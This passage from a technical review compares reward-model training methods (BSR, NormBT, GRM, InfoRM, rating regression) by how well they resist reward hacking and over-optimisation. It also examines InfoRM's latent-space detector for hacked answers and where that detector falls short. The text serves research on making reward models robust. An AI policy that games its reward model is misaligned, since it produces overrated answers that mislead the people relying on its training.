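where $\mu$ is the mean score over the whole dataset and $m$ is the midpoint of a pair's two scores. If the reward model gives one answer 100 and its partner 0, the midpoint is 50, which adds to the variance. The effect is tiny at the settings they used, though. One such pair in an otherwise centred batch of 128 shifts the mean by 0.39, and with $\lambda=0.001$ this adds 0.00015 to the loss. A pair with scores of 50 and −50 adds nothing.

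More plausibly, BSR works by reducing the effect of the hidden states' common component on the scores. The batch mean equals $\eta^{\top}\bar\phi$, where $\bar\phi$ is the average hidden state, so BSR pushes the head towards being perpendicular to that average. Language models' hidden states tend to cluster in one region, so they share a large component. Suppose this component has length 90 in one answer and 93 in another, and the head adds 0.1 points per unit of it. The two answers then get 9.0 and 9.3 points from a property unrelated to their quality. If the head is perpendicular to the component, both get 0. Hong and colleagues don't derive this effect, but it would make scores less sensitive to the norm, as they intended.

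### Familiar and unfamiliar answers

Hong and colleagues tested generalisation with prompts from UltraFeedback, whose answers come from 17 language models, and used ArmoRM as the gold model to label the answers. Each training prompt had four answers. Two formed the training pair, and the other two were used to test the reward model on familiar prompts and familiar response models. They also held out some prompts and generated new answers with four models that had not contributed to the training data. They could then test all four combinations of familiar or new prompts with familiar or new response models.

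The table gives each result as pairwise loss → BSR. The first row is accuracy, and the others are Kendall's τ, which is the share of answer pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. A τ of 0.70 therefore means 85% of pairs are in the right order.

| Prompts | Response models | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.813 → 0.813 | 0.842 → 0.842 | 0.848 → 0.849 | 0.850 → 0.854 |
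| New | Familiar | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.705 → 0.720 |
| Familiar | New | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.592 → 0.599 |
| New | New | 0.507 → 0.521 | 0.557 → 0.557 | 0.609 → 0.631 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

BSR never does noticeably worse and usually does slightly better, especially with the larger models. The biggest gain, 0.024, means about 1.2 percentage points more pairs are in the right order.

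New response models hurt the reward models' performance much more than new prompts do, and BSR barely changes this. On new prompts, switching to new response models lowers τ for Llama 3B by 0.070 with the pairwise loss and by 0.071 with BSR. For Qwen 3B, the drop is 0.118 with the pairwise loss and 0.110 with BSR. BSR seems to make these reward models slightly better in general, but not much less dependent on which model wrote the response. That dependence matters for reward hacking because an optimised policy is in effect a new response model.

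### Does the spread of norms cause the errors?

Hong and colleagues also trained reward models with three other losses that should affect the spread, to see whether generalisation changed as their diagnosis predicts.

- The hinge loss limits the gap, so it should help. On new response models it did slightly better than the pairwise loss with both Llama models and slightly worse with both Qwen models.
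- A loss that adds per-answer cross-entropy to the pairwise loss should push scores further apart and so do harm. It was worse than the pairwise loss in every test.
- A normalised loss divides the gap by $\sqrt{r_c^2+r_r^2}$, which removes any reward for making the scores larger. It should help if growing norms are the problem, but it came last in every test.

The cross-entropy result fits the diagnosis, but it could also come from the way each answer's label depends on its partner. The failure of the normalised loss is harder to reconcile with the diagnosis. Hong and colleagues infer that the norm carries useful information and needs only gentle restraint. However, the normalised gap can't exceed $\sqrt2$, so even a perfectly ranked pair keeps a weight of about 0.20 in the derivative with respect to that gap. Normalising also makes a pair whose scores share a large constant look almost tied.

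They plotted hidden-state norms only for the pairwise loss and BSR, so we can't tell whether dispersion and accuracy moved together for the other three losses. In those plots, BSR's norms were less spread out and stayed in the same range on unfamiliar answers, as the diagnosis predicts. But all the plotted norms lie within about 7% of one another for Qwen and about 2% for Llama. With the angle held fixed, lengthening a hidden state by 7% only raises a score of 5 to 5.35. Unless individual answers vary far more than the plot suggests, large differences between scores must come mainly from the direction of the hidden states.

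An experiment by Xie and colleagues gives more direct evidence on whether differences in norm cause errors, though it had a different purpose. They added layer normalisation, which puts every hidden state on a common scale, before the reward head. If differences in norm were the main source of error, this should have helped substantially. The average RewardBench score was 72.25 both with and without the layer, as results improved on safety questions and worsened on reasoning questions. The experiment used only one 2-billion-parameter model and one benchmark, with no optimisation against the reward model. Even so, the evidence for the norm as a cause is weak, and BSR may work, where it does, for some other reason.

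### A weaker preference for elaborate answers

Hong and colleagues then switched to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the Skywork preference data, and tested on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in hard pairs and the correct answer does in easy pairs.

| Penalty strength λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pairwise loss) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
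| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The abstract of the published version reports a gain of more than 5% on complex preference tasks. But accuracy rises only on the hard pairs, where the strongest penalty adds 7.9 points. The same penalty lowers accuracy on the easy pairs by 6.5 points and leaves overall accuracy unchanged. A reward model that relied less on style, but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, would produce this pattern.

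That could still be valuable for resisting hacking, because style is so easy for a policy to exploit. The baseline is Skywork's own published reward model, so other differences in training may have contributed to the result. These differences don't affect the trend from the weakest to the strongest penalty.

Hong and colleagues also measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the hidden states spread. It would be 30 if the hidden states varied equally in 30 directions and not at all in others. The baseline's effective rank was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, while BSR's was 33.5 and 33.6. The researchers interpret the baseline's increase as a sign of overfitting. These measurements show that the two models represent the training data differently, but they don't link that difference to particular errors.

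Xie and colleagues tested BSR independently and found no benefit. They trained Gemma-2B on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and obtained a RewardBench average of 72.23 with BSR and 72.25 without it. This suggests that BSR doesn't generally improve accuracy. It doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' results, because RewardBench doesn't isolate style as RM-Bench does, and their own gains were smallest for their small models.

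### Policies trained with BSR

The most relevant evidence comes from a gold-model experiment in which Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against each of two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one trained with the pairwise loss and one with BSR. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that draws several answers to a prompt (two here) and compares each answer's score with the average of the others. Both proxy scores kept rising over five epochs. The gold score levelled off in the second half of training with the pairwise reward model but kept rising with the BSR one.

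The centring itself can't explain this result. With two answers per prompt, RLOO uses only the difference between their scores, so a constant added to both cancels out. BSR must have changed the gaps between scores or the ranking of the answers.

The score-scale confound is probably small here, since the two proxy scores rose by similar amounts and both policies reached KL divergences of around 15. But the gold scores are plotted against training time instead of KL, and the late difference between them spans only the top 15% of the normalised scale. The experiment shows a modest delay in over-optimisation for one pair of reward models, but training did not continue long enough to show a decline in gold score with either.

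For the larger reward models, Hong and colleagues had no gold model and used AlpacaEval 2.0, with its correction for length.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59 |
| Trained with the pairwise reward model | 2,180 | 8.41 |
| Trained with the BSR reward model | 1,337 | 9.02 |

The reported 7% gain in win rate is relative. The rate rose from 8.41% to 9.02%, or 0.6 percentage points. Chittepu and colleagues' results on the same benchmark had an uncertainty of about one point at similar win rates, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The 40% cut in length is relative to the starting policy, and the answers are 39% shorter than those of the policy trained with the pairwise reward model.

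The shorter answers fit the RM-Bench result, in which BSR weakened the preference for elaborate style. They don't show that BSR prevented length hacking, because the policy trained with the pairwise reward model hadn't lengthened its answers. The KL penalty was also considerably weaker relative to the scores in the pairwise run, because both runs used $\beta=0.05$ but the average score rose during training by about 6 points with the pairwise reward model (from around −11 to −5) and by about 2 points with BSR (from around −1 to 1).

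### Normalising updates by distance

Xie and colleagues respond differently to the distances between hidden states. Their method, NormBT, leaves the scores alone and rescales each pair's loss to offset the weak updates that pairs with similar hidden states receive:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathrm{sg}\!\left[\frac{\mu}{\lVert\phi_c-\phi_r\rVert+\epsilon}\right]\log\sigma(r_c-r_r).$$

Here $\mu$ is a running average of the distance between paired hidden states, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and sg again stands for "stop gradient". If the average distance is 20, a pair at a distance of 5 gets four times its usual weight, and one at 40 gets half. If the two pairs are equally misranked, they now update the head by the same amount, whereas without the weighting the second pair's update would be eight times as large as the first's.

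This cancellation is exact only for the head. For the whole network, the distance is a stand-in for how strongly the gap responds to a change in parameters. The correlation between the two was 0.93 for Gemma-2B. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later. Removing the running average lowered the RewardBench average from 73.6 to 67.8.

NormBT raised that average by 1.2 to 1.7 points in all four combinations of two base models and two datasets, and its results on reasoning questions by 3.3 to 7.6 points. With five random seeds on a smaller dataset, the mean gain was 1.5 points overall and 5.2 on reasoning. On RM-Bench, results improved by 3.0 points on the hard pairs and fell by 0.8 on the easy ones, a better trade-off than BSR's, though from a much lower base of 29.5%.

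In best-of-n sampling with up to 402 answers, a reward model trained with NormBT selected answers with higher gold scores than the pairwise baseline did, but Xie and colleagues did not train any policies with reinforcement learning. Like any rescaled pairwise loss, NormBT still lets gaps grow, so it does not protect against extreme scores. It could also make the reward model worse on noisy data. When two answers are close together because they are equally good, the label is arbitrary, and NormBT would amplify it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk and chose datasets where they expected few such pairs.

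### Margins and penalties together

Margin losses widen the gaps between scores, and Hong and colleagues blame widening gaps for poor generalisation. How much margins conflict with penalties on the scores depends on the penalty. For a single pair, the margin loss depends only on the difference between the scores, and the squared-sum penalty only on their sum. Scores of 1.5 and −1.5 satisfy a margin of 3 and sum to zero, so the squared-sum penalty is zero. BSR doesn't depend on the gap either. A conflict arises when one answer appears in several pairs, or when different answers share features, because the scores can't then all be symmetrical around zero.

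A penalty on the squares of the scores does oppose the margin in every pair, since

$$r_c^2+r_r^2=\tfrac12\big[(r_c+r_r)^2+(r_c-r_r)^2\big].$$

With a penalty strength of $\lambda$ and the pair centred on zero, the best gap $\Delta$ under a margin of $m$ satisfies $\sigma(m-\Delta)=\lambda\Delta$. For $\lambda=0.1$, the best gap is about 1.6 with no margin, 2.2 with a margin of 1 and 3.6 with a margin of 3, so it widens by about two-thirds of the margin. Stronger preferences still get wider gaps, but the penalty keeps those gaps finite, whereas a margin alone lets them grow without limit.

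There is little evidence on which of the two matters more. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, margins based on the dataset's ratings lowered the RewardBench average by about one point for both base models. Adding NormBT to the margin loss raised Gemma-2B's average to 72.3, the same as with the plain pairwise loss but below the 73.6 it reached with NormBT and no margin. Yang and colleagues, however, found that a margin made best-of-n selection somewhat more robust.

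## Auxiliary losses on the model's internal representation

A penalty on the scores acts only on the last step of a reward model's computation. How the model scores unfamiliar text depends largely on the hidden states beneath the reward head, which the training comparisons constrain only loosely. Yang and colleagues add a loss term meant to preserve what the pretrained network already encodes in these states, while *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds one that aims to discard whatever does not help predict preferences.

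### How a new reward head distorts pretrained features

A new reward head starts with random weights, and this affects the network beneath it. The derivative of the pairwise loss with respect to the preferred answer's hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\phi_c}=-(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the head's weight vector and $\Delta$ the score gap. For the rejected answer the sign is reversed. Training on a pair therefore pushes the preferred answer's hidden state along $\eta$ and the rejected answer's against it. Early in training, $\eta$ is still close to random, so the push rearranges the features in a direction that has nothing to do with quality. The head then adapts to the rearranged features. On text unlike the training data, the hidden states may have changed less or in other ways, and the head's scores become unreliable.

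To check whether this distortion happens in preference learning, Yang and colleagues froze the pretrained network of gemma-2B-it and trained only a nonlinear head on 8,000 pairs. Training the network as well raised accuracy on Unified-Feedback, the source of the training pairs, from 62.2% to 66.1%. On two tests that differ from the training data, it lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 68.8% to 65.1% and made almost no difference on MT-Bench (67.6% and 67.7%). With 40,000 or 400,000 pairs, training the whole network gave higher accuracy on all three tests, so distortion seems to matter most when preference data is scarce.

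### Keeping the language-model head

The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) of Yang and colleagues keeps the language-model head that developers usually throw away. It sits beside the new reward head and reads the same hidden states. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairwise}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

The default text loss raises the probability that the language-model head gives to the preferred answer:

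$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_{\text{LM}}(y_c\mid x)\big),\qquad \beta=0.1.$$

If training rearranged the hidden states so much that the language-model head could no longer predict sensible text, this loss would rise sharply.

The default $\alpha$ is only 0.01, but the text loss adds up over the whole answer. If a preferred answer has 200 tokens with an average log probability of −1 per token, $\beta\log\pi_{\text{LM}}$ is −20, so the text loss is about 20 and contributes about 0.2 after weighting. The pairwise loss contributes 0.69 when the two scores are equal. For answers this improbable, the text loss is almost exactly a tenth of the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $-\log\pi_{\text{LM}}$. Yang and colleagues found that the ordinary loss worked about as well once they had retuned $\alpha$.

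They also tried the DPO loss as the text loss, with and without a reference model.

### The game behind the loss

Yang and colleagues derive these text losses from a game between the reward model and a policy that exploits it:

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairwise}}(\theta)+\gamma\max_\pi J(\theta,\pi)\Big\},\qquad J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_\theta(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

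The policy $\pi$ maximises $J$, its score minus a KL penalty, and the reward model's loss grows with the maximum $J$ that the policy can reach. For a fixed reward model, the best policy is $\pi^* = \pi_0 e^{r/\beta}/Z$, the exact solution given by Rafailov and colleagues. Substituting $\pi^*$ into $J$ gives $\beta\log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts.

Penalising $\log Z$ would target errors that barely change the pairwise loss. In the earlier example, the starting model writes a bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model scores it 10 and everything else 0. Ranking that answer wrongly raises the average pairwise loss by about 0.002. With $\beta=1$, the same error raises $\log Z$ from 0 to 1.16, because $Z$ averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's answers and a few very high scores dominate that average.

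However, $\log Z$ also rises if every score rises by the same amount, so the derivation needs a zero point. Yang and colleagues assume a fixed "calibration policy" whose answers score zero on average. Rewriting each score as $\beta(\log\pi^*-\log\pi_0+\log Z)$ and averaging over that policy's answers gives

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log Z]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big].$$

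If the calibration answers are the preferred answers in the dataset, the right-hand side equals the usual loss for fine-tuning $\pi^*$ on them, up to a constant. To get the DPO term, Yang and colleagues set aside part of the original pairwise loss and write its scores in terms of $\pi^*$, which turns that part into the DPO loss without adding a new constraint.

In the derivation, the scores completely determine $\pi^*$, so making the preferred answers more probable under $\pi^*$ means lowering the scores of other answers relative to them. In practice, GRM replaces $\pi^*$ with the language-model head, whose probabilities need not match the scores. The reward head could give 10 points to the rare bad answer without changing the text loss, as long as the language-model head still predicted the preferred answers equally well. GRM training also doesn't enforce the zero average for preferred answers.

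Yang and colleagues say openly that they relax the link between the two heads. They considered keeping it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairwise}}-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x,y_c)]+\gamma\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log Z(x)],$$

in which a constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels out. They decided against it because computing $Z$ over a language model's possible answers is too inefficient. A modest sample would also usually miss an answer that occurs once in 10,000 tries. The game therefore motivates GRM's loss, but GRM doesn't inherit its protection against a hostile policy. Any resistance to hacking has to come from the features that the text loss preserves.

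### GRM's accuracy

The accuracy figures below are for gemma-2B-it. The ensemble averages the scores of three reward models trained with the pairwise loss.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Pairwise loss | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM, DPO loss | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
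| 400,000 | GRM, preferred answers | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Pairwise loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM, DPO loss | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| 40,000 | GRM, preferred answers | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 training pairs, the default GRM scored 6.4 points higher than the pairwise-loss model on HHH-Alignment but only 1.1 points higher on data like its training set. This is consistent with the text loss mainly protecting features that matter for unfamiliar text. HHH-Alignment has only around 220 comparisons, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but the default GRM's lead was even larger with 40,000 pairs.

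The DPO version lost most of its advantage on HHH-Alignment when data was scarce. Yang and colleagues suggest that the loss on preferred answers works better because it is the part derived from the adversarial term, but the practical method removes the link to that term. A simpler explanation seems more likely to be that the DPO loss uses the same labels as the pairwise loss, whereas predicting the preferred answers' text gives the network a different task.

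GRM's default reward head also has two layers, while the pairwise baseline has one, so the table shows the combined effect of the extra layer and the auxiliary loss. Yang and colleagues also tested GRM with a single-layer head on RewardBench, which helps to separate the two. With 400,000 pairs, this version raised the average from 68.2 to 71.5 for Gemma and from 76.3 to 79.5 for Mistral-7B. With 40,000 pairs, the Gemma average rose from 64.5 to 69.5 and the Mistral average from 68.2 to 78.3. The extra layer can't explain these gains. However, most of Mistral's gain with 40,000 pairs came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing alone reached 79.7% on the same questions, so much of that increase may not come from preserving features.

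### GRM under optimisation

Yang and colleagues tested GRM in the same gold-model experiments as the margin and smoothing baselines. In best-of-n sampling, GRM's gold score rose along with its proxy score up to n = 405. With the 7-billion-parameter proxies, GRM's gold score rose about 1.5 points above the starting policy's, compared with 0.5 for the pairwise baseline.

The gap was wider in PPO. The PPO runs trained gemma-2B-it for one pass over the 20,000 training prompts, without a KL penalty. Both of GRM's scores rose, while the baselines showed over-optimisation early in training. Without the penalty, smaller scores couldn't have kept the GRM policy closer to its starting point in the way described earlier, so this is better evidence than most PPO comparisons.

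In a third experiment, Yang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 25% of the training pairs. Over-optimisation became more severe for most reward models in both best-of-n and PPO, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and didn't drop much afterwards. Predicting text may help here because a swapped label reverses the reward head's training signal but only makes the language-model head learn from a worse answer, which is usually still fluent and relevant. They acknowledge that real labelling errors are less random than these. A consistent bias among labellers would be harder to resist.

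All the prompts in these experiments came from Unified-Feedback, and PPO used the same prompts the reward models were trained on. Later work found that GRM's gold score falls under best-of-n sampling on new prompts. The optimisation experiments also lack a pairwise baseline with GRM's two-layer head. The experiments show a large improvement on prompts from the training dataset, but they do not show that GRM removes over-optimisation in general.

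### Passing the answer through a noisy code

InfoRM, the reward model that Miao and colleagues propose, takes the opposite approach. A linear layer turns the hidden state into a much shorter code $s$, typically of 128 numbers, and a small network $g$, the decoder, computes the score from this code alone. Each number in the code is noisy:

$$s_k=\mu_k+\tau_k\,\epsilon_k,$$

where the network chooses the mean $\mu_k$ and the noise level $\tau_k$ for each answer, and $\epsilon_k$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution.

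The training objective uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With $X$ for the input, $S$ for the code and $Y$ for the preference label, InfoRM aims to maximise

$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y).$$

The first term rewards a code that predicts the label. The second penalises information the code retains about the input beyond what the label reveals. Neither term can be computed directly for a language model, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound on the objective, which they derive in three steps.

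1. The average log probability that the decoder gives to the labels is, apart from a constant, a lower bound on $I(S;Y)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the negative of the pairwise loss.
2. The total information $I(X;S)$ is at least as large as $I(X;S\mid Y)$, so they penalise the total.
3. $I(X;S)$ is the average KL divergence from each answer's code distribution to the distribution of all codes. Replacing the latter with a standard normal distribution can only increase this average, and makes it easy to compute.

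The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(g(s_c)-g(s_r)\big)+\beta\sum_{i\in\{c,r\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S\mid x,y_i)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where the last $I$ is the identity matrix. Each KL term equals $\frac12\sum_k(\mu_k^2+\tau_k^2-1-\log\tau_k^2)$.

For example, suppose the code is a single number with mean 1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one, the noise has standard deviation 1 for both, and the score rises with the code. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for the pair is 0.1, and noise reverses the ranking about 8% of the time. Halving both standard deviations adds 0.064 to the penalty and cuts reversals to about 0.2%. Training will keep a property of the answer in the code only if encoding it reduces the ranking loss by more than it increases the penalty.

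The second step changes the objective only slightly when $\beta$ is small. Because the code depends on the label only through the input, $I(X;S)=I(X;S\mid Y)+I(S;Y)$. Penalising the total $I(X;S)$ is therefore the same as maximising $(1-\beta)I(S;Y)-\beta I(X;S\mid Y)$. With $\beta=0.1$, this raises the penalty on irrelevant information, relative to the weight on label information, from 0.1 to about 0.11.

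A more serious problem is that the loss only removes information that doesn't help predict the labels, while Miao and colleagues want to remove features, such as length, that people don't value for their own sake. If longer answers win more often in the dataset, length helps predict the labels, and it is easy to encode. The bottleneck could even keep length and drop factual accuracy, which is harder to encode. It should work better against details that matched the labels by chance in a few training pairs.

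### Policies trained with InfoRM

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM with a gold model built on Vicuna-7B. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the proxy reward models were Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the policy was trained against the standard reward model, its gold score fell and its proxy score rose as PPO moved it further from its starting point. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, whether or not 25% of the training labels were wrong. When PPO used prompts from Flan, which was not the source of the comparison data, results with the standard reward model deteriorated badly, while results with InfoRM stayed fairly stable.

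They also tested the standard reward model with a range of KL penalties, using the noisy labels. Penalties up to 0.001 helped and stronger ones hurt the final result, but InfoRM outperformed the standard model at every setting. This makes it unlikely that InfoRM did better only because it produced smaller scores.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the tests to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4 judged the policies. They also added a penalty during policy training, called information bottleneck latent regularisation (IBL):

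$$R=r-\gamma D(s),\qquad D(s)=\sqrt{(s-m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-m)}.$$

$m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the codes of the starting policy's answers. $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code lies from the mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. For normally distributed codes of 128 numbers, an ordinary answer has a distance of about $\sqrt{128}\approx 11.3$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the penalty is about 1.1 points for that answer and 2.3 for one twice as far from the mean.

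The table shows how often each policy won and lost against one trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Starting model | InfoRM, helpful | InfoRM, harmless | InfoRM with IBL, helpful | InfoRM with IBL, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 76.1 / 8.8 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
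| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 64.8 / 11.3 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 71.2 / 6.9 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

InfoRM alone did much better than the standard model on helpful prompts, but on harmless prompts it lost for Qwen2.5 and, narrowly, for Llama3. This contradicts the paper's claim that InfoRM consistently outperforms existing methods. Miao and colleagues also report that InfoRM's win rate on harmless prompts declined late in training. With IBL added, InfoRM won all eight comparisons.

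For Llama3, the KL penalty evidently made the standard policy less helpful, and so a weaker baseline on helpful prompts. The InfoRM policy beat the standard policy without the penalty by 40.5% to 20.1% on these prompts, a smaller lead than it had over the standard policy with the penalty. A fairer test of IBL uses InfoRM in both policies and compares IBL with the KL penalty. In that test, IBL won 51% to 62% of comparisons on helpful prompts and lost 13% to 17%, but it led by only about 4 to 6 points on harmless prompts.

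Llama2 policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers to helpful prompts than those trained with the standard reward model, and IBL shortened them further. Any bias GPT-4 has toward long answers therefore probably doesn't explain InfoRM's lead. The bottleneck apparently weakened the reward for length here, though its loss doesn't guarantee this.

InfoRM's ranking accuracy follows GRM's pattern, but more weakly. Across the four models, InfoRM gained 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench and stayed within half a point of the standard model on at least three-quarters of the familiar tests. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, it gained only 0.4 to 1.2 points, less than one would expect if the bottleneck filtered out style in general.

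### Detecting hacked answers in the code

Miao and colleagues noticed that answers showing signs of hacking lay far from the starting policy's answers in InfoRM's code space. Their first detector grouped a policy's codes into clusters and added up each cluster's distance from the nearest ordinary answer, weighted by the cluster's size. In one run with the standard reward model, this index jumped between steps 600 and 700. The 2025 detector uses the Mahalanobis distance instead:

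1. Compute the codes of answers from the starting policy and from the optimised policy.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the starting policy's codes.
3. Compute each optimised answer's squared distance from that mean. For normally distributed codes, it follows a known distribution, the chi-squared, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large.
4. Flag answers for which this probability is below 0.01, and report the share of answers flagged.

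Miao and colleagues examined policies based on all four models on 15 datasets. In every case, the hacked answers had much larger distances than the other answers. On the one model and dataset where they compared measures, the two groups overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance. Outliers in a standard reward model's hidden states weren't reliably hacked answers, so the detector needs an InfoRM model. That model can still monitor a policy trained against a different reward model. Stopping such a run when the share of flagged answers rose gave better policies than training with a KL penalty.

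GPT-4 labelled an answer from the optimised policy as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request, or contained content unrelated to the question. It didn't check whether the reward model had overrated the answer. The three failures it looked for are blatant, and a repetitive or irrelevant answer could well stand out in many representations. A fluent answer with a confident factual error wouldn't be labelled as hacked, although a reward model may overrate it. The results therefore suggest that the method detects degenerate answers, but they don't show how well it detects subtle hacking.

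The tests come from InfoRM's own developers, who used the same labelling method throughout. The 15 datasets vary the prompts, but they don't supply 15 independent sets of policies or human labels. The developers also affected the statistics by applying a mapping that makes hacked answers easier to distinguish and by removing outlying codes so that the rest looked closer to a normal distribution. After this filtering, the 0.01 threshold no longer means that the detector flags 1% of ordinary answers. An independent test would fix the threshold in advance and measure false alarms on policies that had really improved.

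The share of flagged answers is also weak evidence that IBL prevents hacking. IBL penalises the same distance that the detector measures, so a policy trained with it should have few answers flagged, whether or not they are good. GPT-4's win rates are more informative because they don't depend on that distance.

The theory behind IBL has similar limits. Miao and colleagues show that IBL matches a cautious form of reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximises the lowest score consistent with the comparisons. Their proof assumes that scores are a linear function of the code and that the training answers resemble the starting policy's. In the experiments, the decoder was nonlinear and the comparisons came from Anthropic's dataset, not from the starting policy.

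### Can a reward model preserve and compress?

GRM and InfoRM seem to conflict, since predicting text requires a great deal of information that preferences don't. But they constrain different parts of the network. GRM's text loss acts on the full hidden state, while InfoRM's penalty acts on the code computed from it. A reward model could keep a rich hidden state for the language-model head and pass only a compressed code to the reward decoder:

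$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairwise}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

GRM's regularizer and the bottleneck's compression penalty could complement each other. The features GRM preserves include length and tone, which the reward head can still use. A bottleneck limits how many features the decoder can use, but it doesn't keep training from distorting them. The two would conflict if the compression penalty were applied to the hidden state itself, or if the trainable part of the network had too little capacity for both losses.

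The published results don't show which approach works better, because the gold-model experiments used different base models, comparison data and gold models. A direct comparison would train four reward models on the same data: one with neither loss term, two with one term each, and one with both. All four need the same decoder, so that the effect of an extra layer or a shorter code isn't mistaken for the effect of a new loss. A fifth model with the noisy code but no KL penalty would show whether compression matters or noise alone is enough.

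The optimisation tests should compare policies at equal KL divergence, continue past the peak in gold score, and use several random seeds and prompts from outside the training data. Human raters should judge a sample of the answers without knowing their distance in InfoRM's latent space. The sample should include fluent answers that the proxy scores highly but the gold model doesn't.

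## Regression on absolute ratings and several attributes

GRM and InfoRM add loss terms but no new judgments about the answers. A developer can instead have annotators rate each answer on its own and train the reward model to predict the ratings. These ratings provide a scale and zero point, which comparisons leave undetermined. Rating several attributes might also make it harder for a policy to raise its score through one feature alone.

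### Predicting ratings

For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two answers each, three to five annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A regression reward model has a head with one output per attribute, and training minimises the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(r_k(x,y)-a_k\big)^2,$$

where $r_k$ is the predicted score for attribute $k$ and $a_k$ is the annotators' average rating.

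Suppose two answers to the same prompt have helpfulness ratings of 4 and 3. The table gives both losses for several pairs of scores.

| Scores | Pairwise loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 104 and 103 | 0.31 | 20,000 |
| 40 and 30 | 0.00005 | 2,025 |
| 3.5 and 3.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

The pairwise loss is the same for the first two rows and lowest for the third. The squared error is lowest when the scores equal the ratings. Squared error also puts scores for different prompts on a common scale. If two answers to another prompt are rated 1 and 0, the pairwise loss is the same for scores of 4 and 3 as for scores of 1 and 0, but regression would lower the scores of 4 and 3 by three points each.

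The derivative of the squared error is $2(r_k-a_k)$, so a training step raises a score below the rating, lowers one above it and doesn't change one equal to it. The pairwise loss, by contrast, keeps widening the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report that reward models trained with regression typically give scores between 0 and 4. Their best pairwise-trained model gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer scoring −15 was equally likely to be preferred or rejected. A developer can therefore filter data with a fixed threshold on regression scores, but not on pairwise scores.

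Scores can fall outside this range on unfamiliar text. The head is linear, so an unusual hidden state can produce a score of 10, and the squared error only penalises such scores on answers that annotators have rated. Regression therefore doesn't rule out the rare, extremely overrated answers that optimisation finds.

### What ratings cost

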